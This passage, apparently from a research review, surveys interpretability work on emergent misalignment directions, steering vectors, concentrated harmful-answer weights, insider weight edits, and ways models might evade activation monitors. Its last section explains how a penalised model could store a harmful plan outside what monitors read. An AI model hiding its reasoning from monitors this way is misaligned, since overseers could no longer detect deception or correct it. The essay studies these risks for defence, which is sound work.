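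*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identifies a candidate for the common structure in a model before any harmful training. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model read the same answers twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. The differences in its activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, and these subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would. Removing this structure from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%, although this control did not match the squared length removed. Adding the structure to the original model, without fine-tuning, made as many as 45% of its answers misaligned.

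The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. That behaviour was giving bad advice, so losing it does little harm. But the subspace might then carry the ability to represent any bad character, which a novelist or a fraud investigator would want the model to keep. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, report a more selective result. They set a small number of weights to zero before fine-tuning, which reduced broad misalignment while the model still learned the narrow task. In most cases, zeroing weights identified using one subject also helped with another.

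A common direction may be better for preventing misalignment than for reversing it. When Nadaf removed the subspace from an already misaligned model, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared, and three attempts to edit it out of the weights failed. After one of them, an injection of the same strength as before was enough to bring the misalignment back. Partial reversal does seem possible in larger models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty direction from the original Llama-3.3-70B and added it to a version that had become misaligned through risky financial data, which lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 41% to between 21% and 24%.

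Nearly all of these results come from datasets in which a user asks for advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of datasets, including a harmless one in which the model claims odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the datasets as code with the same content.

| Model | First training set | Second training set | Similarity of misalignment directions |
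|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice | Financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | Odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | Medical advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | Odd tastes written as code | −0.12 |

*Average cosine similarity over all layers.*

The directions agree when the datasets look like conversations, and much less when one of them looks like code. Directions with low similarity can still share a small common part, as the function vectors for open and multiple-choice questions do, so these figures don't rule out convergence. Removing the Olmo medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%. A developer who relied on a universal misalignment direction could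 therefore have more than tripled this model's rate of misaligned answers. Removing a random direction of the same size would show whether the rise is specific to the insecure-code direction, but either way a direction needs testing on each kind of fine-tune before anyone relies on it.

### Steering into the shared subspace

A steering vector is a direction that engineers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way, for example towards politeness. If it overlaps a subspace that many tasks need, it may disturb those tasks too. This could plausibly happen with the subspace that Shao and colleagues identified, because removing it pushed accuracy on several question sets close to chance.

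They measured the overlap by dividing the length of a steering vector's component in the subspace by the vector's full length. The result was between 0.386 and 0.405 on three question sets, or 15–16% in squared length, the measure used for removals. A random direction would have, on average, only about 1% of its squared length in a 48-dimensional subspace of Llama-2-7B-Chat's residual stream. They then tried to repair the vectors by subtracting the overlapping component.

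| Question set | Average effect, original → repaired | Effect with the worst prompt wording, original → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 0.0383 → 0.0312 | 0.0357 → 0.0267 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.0173 → 0.0162 | 0.0104 → 0.0089 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.0099 → 0.0154 | −0.0007 → 0.0028 |

*Shift towards the intended answer; a negative number is a shift the wrong way.*

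The repair helps on SST-2 and hurts slightly on RTE. On BoolQ, it shortens the vector by about 9% but weakens its average effect by 19%, so the overlapping component apparently contributed to that effect. The spread across wordings narrowed only on RTE in these results, although Shao and colleagues write that the repair often makes steering less sensitive to wording. Their recommendation to use the overlap to diagnose interference, and not as a general repair, fits the results better.

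Orgad and colleagues note that a model's refusal of harmful requests can also depend on very few directions in its activations. They found that the ability to write harmful answers is similarly concentrated, in about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion. Setting these weights to zero sharply reduced harmful answers of every kind they tested, including kinds they had not used to find the weights, and left most other abilities largely intact. The largest loss was in following instructions, partly because the model became too cautious.

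This separation appeared mainly in models that had been through alignment training, which teaches models, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. Across checkpoints of one OLMo model, the separation developed gradually during that training. Safety training may therefore create some of the concentration that makes a model easier to correct and to damage.

### Accidental damage

When many tasks depend on a small shared part of a model, damage to that part does more harm, but random damage is less likely to reach it. This is why random removals did so little damage to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The danger comes from non-random edits, because steering vectors overlap the shared subspace much more than chance would predict, and software that shrinks a model by deleting weights could delete one of the few that every task needs.

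Engineers can catch many of these accidents with ordinary tests, because damage to a part that every task uses shows up on every task. A fault that affected only legal questions in Portuguese would be much harder to notice. Engineers can also measure a vector's overlap with the shared subspace before using it. Shao and colleagues also suggest judging steering vectors by their effect while the model is writing its answer. For four collections of vectors, rankings made this way correlated with the vectors' later usefulness at 0.59 to 0.77, while rankings based on the processing of the prompt correlated at −0.37 to 0.17. Concentration does moderate harm here, and developers can protect against it with little effort.

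### An attacker with access to the weights

Shao and colleagues warn that people with access to a model's internals could exploit shared directions to manipulate its behaviour more broadly. They consider the risk limited because finding the directions requires access to the model's activations and a separate search for each model. Someone who can only send prompts gains nothing directly from this work.

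How much an insider gains depends on what the shared part carries. If Shao and colleagues' subspace is mostly a general precondition, as the patching results in early layers suggest, disturbing it would break the model rather than control it, and users would quickly notice. The J-space is a more serious target because it carries content. An attacker could make the same edits as an auditor who removes a model's suspicion that it is being tested, or the words that keep it honest after reflection training. Each of these edits changes one disposition and leaves the model fluent.

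Concentration hurts in this case, but mostly by making attacks easier. Anyone with a model's weights can also fine-tune it. Orgad and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers their method had removed, so the method gives little protection once the weights are public. For a closed model, the best protection is to control who can edit its weights and activations. A developer could also regularly check the few components that safety behaviour depends on, which would be harder if that behaviour were spread over the whole network.

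### A model whose reasoning goes elsewhere

A shared workspace helps overseers detect deception only if the deceptive reasoning passes through it. Gurnee and colleagues write that they "do not feel comfortable" claiming that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. Routine processing can bypass the J-space, and a harmful behaviour might become routine if training reinforces it often enough. A plan could also depend on a concept that no single token names.

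Monitors that identify the model's task from its attention heads have a similar problem. Instructions and examples rely on mostly different heads, so Davidson and colleagues expect tasks to be difficult to monitor across all the ways they can be presented. A monitor trained to recognise a forbidden task from examples might miss it when a user asks for it in a sentence.

Training can make these gaps worse. Suppose a monitor reads the first entry of an activation, while the later layers act on the sum of the first two. A harmful plan is stored as (1, 0), so the reading is 1 and the effect is 1. If developers penalise the reading during training, two changes would satisfy them:

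(0, 0): reading 0, effect 0

(0, 1): reading 0, effect 1

A model that is penalised during training for representing a plan can either drop the plan or store it somewhere else. If the plan earns a reward, storing it elsewhere scores higher. *The Story So Far*, an explainer on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, makes this argument about a model that is penalised for thinking about cats and moves the concept to a different place. It adds that blocking a concept after training is not entirely safe either, because the model may already have other ways to reach the same result.

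Some evidence suggests that pushing a model's activations away from a direction can increase the behavior the push is meant to prevent. Nadaf reports an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who pushed a seven-billion-weight model away from a harmful persona throughout fine-tuning. The rate of broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, while a push of the same size in a random direction lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to training compensating for the push. Their experiment used one training run per condition. Nadaf removed the direction instead and found the opposite effect, so the outcome seems to depend on how the pressure is applied.

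The J-lens has an advantage over a fixed detector because it finds directions by their effect on what the model is likely to say. If training moves a concept to a different direction, developers could refit the lens and might find the concept again. Refitting would stop working if training also penalised the refitted lens, because the model could then learn to use the concept without being disposed to talk about it.

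Reflection training raises a milder version of the same concern. It fills the J-space with words like "honest", so those words become weaker evidence of honesty for an auditor. The removal experiment suggests that these words influence behaviour, at least in the test with planted bugs, but developers would have to repeat the experiment for each new model. They could also keep some readings out of training and use them only for audits. If a model reasons outside the J-space, concentration doesn't help overseers, and it can hurt them if they take an unremarkable J-lens list as proof that nothing is wrong.
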